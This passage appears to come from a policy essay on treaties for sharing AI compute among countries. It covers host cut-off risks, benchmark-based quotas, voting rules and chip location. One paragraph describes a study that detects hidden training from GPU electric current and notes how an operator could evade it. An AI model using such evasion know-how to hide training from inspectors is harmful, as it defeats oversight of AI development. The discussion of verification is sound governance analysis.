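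These restrictions applied to models, not computing time, so they are a more direct warning for a tier that includes hosted models, where members could lose the models but keep their computing hours. But a government that can cut off foreign users of a commercial product within days could do the same to foreign users of a cluster on its territory.

The host could also keep its promise and still deliver less over time, because chips wear out and become obsolete. MIRI expects this to gradually weaken countries outside its proposed coalition, and it would weaken an outer member whose treaty guaranteed 500 H100s in the same way.

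### Quotas, votes and local machines

Giving each member a share of the project's total capacity would protect members from ageing chips, but the treaty would have to measure that capacity in work done instead of GPU-hours. Zachariadis and colleagues describe two systems that already measure computing this way. ACCESS, an American research computing program, uses benchmark results to set exchange rates between machines, so researchers can move their credits between them. CERN's computing grid has adopted a benchmark based on real physics software, with results that vary by less than 1%. A joint project would need its own benchmark for AI training and inference, and would have to update it as methods changed.

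The treaty should also say who can suspend a member, on what grounds and with how much notice. Under MIRI's draft, states that withdraw have 12 months to help neutralise their clusters and other dangerous assets. An outer member could ask for a similar period during which the host must keep supplying compute hours. This would help in a dispute like Switzerland's, but the host would probably not honour it in a war.

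Voting rights might protect outer members less than they appear to. Under Forethought's plan, a simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could decide them with its 52% of the votes. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. The plan lists alignment targets, weight releases and deployment as major decisions, but not computing time, so the United States could cut outer members' hours on its own.

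Adding cuts to the list would force the United States to persuade at least five other founders. That would be difficult, but those founders might also want the chips. A better rule would require the consent of most outer members for any lasting cut. The host could still have a short emergency power. MIRI's draft treaty gives its technical body a similar power to change computing limits for 30 days unless the treaty's council objects.

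Members are best protected against a sudden cut when the machines are on their own soil. Forethought would spread its data centres across the founding countries, with half in the United States, and let the leaders of every founding country shut them down. This protects the founders from each other but doesn't protect outer members. In the 20-member example, the project could put 500 chips in each country, but members could not then combine them efficiently for a large run. Two sites with 5,000 chips each would allow larger projects, but the other 18 members would depend on the two host countries.

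The core members would worry about losing control of those chips, because a country could expel the inspectors and train whatever it liked. While inspectors still had access, sensors might help them detect hidden training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on a single chip by recording the electric current during permitted work and flagging anything that looked different. The method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. But it could miss hidden training if the operator had secretly trained a model while the inspector was recording the permitted work. It also treated all training as forbidden, whereas outer members would be allowed to train small models.

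Even with chips at home, a member would depend on the core for spare parts and replacements. If a dispute cut off that supply, the member could keep using its existing chips for a few years while it finished its research projects and looked for another supplier.
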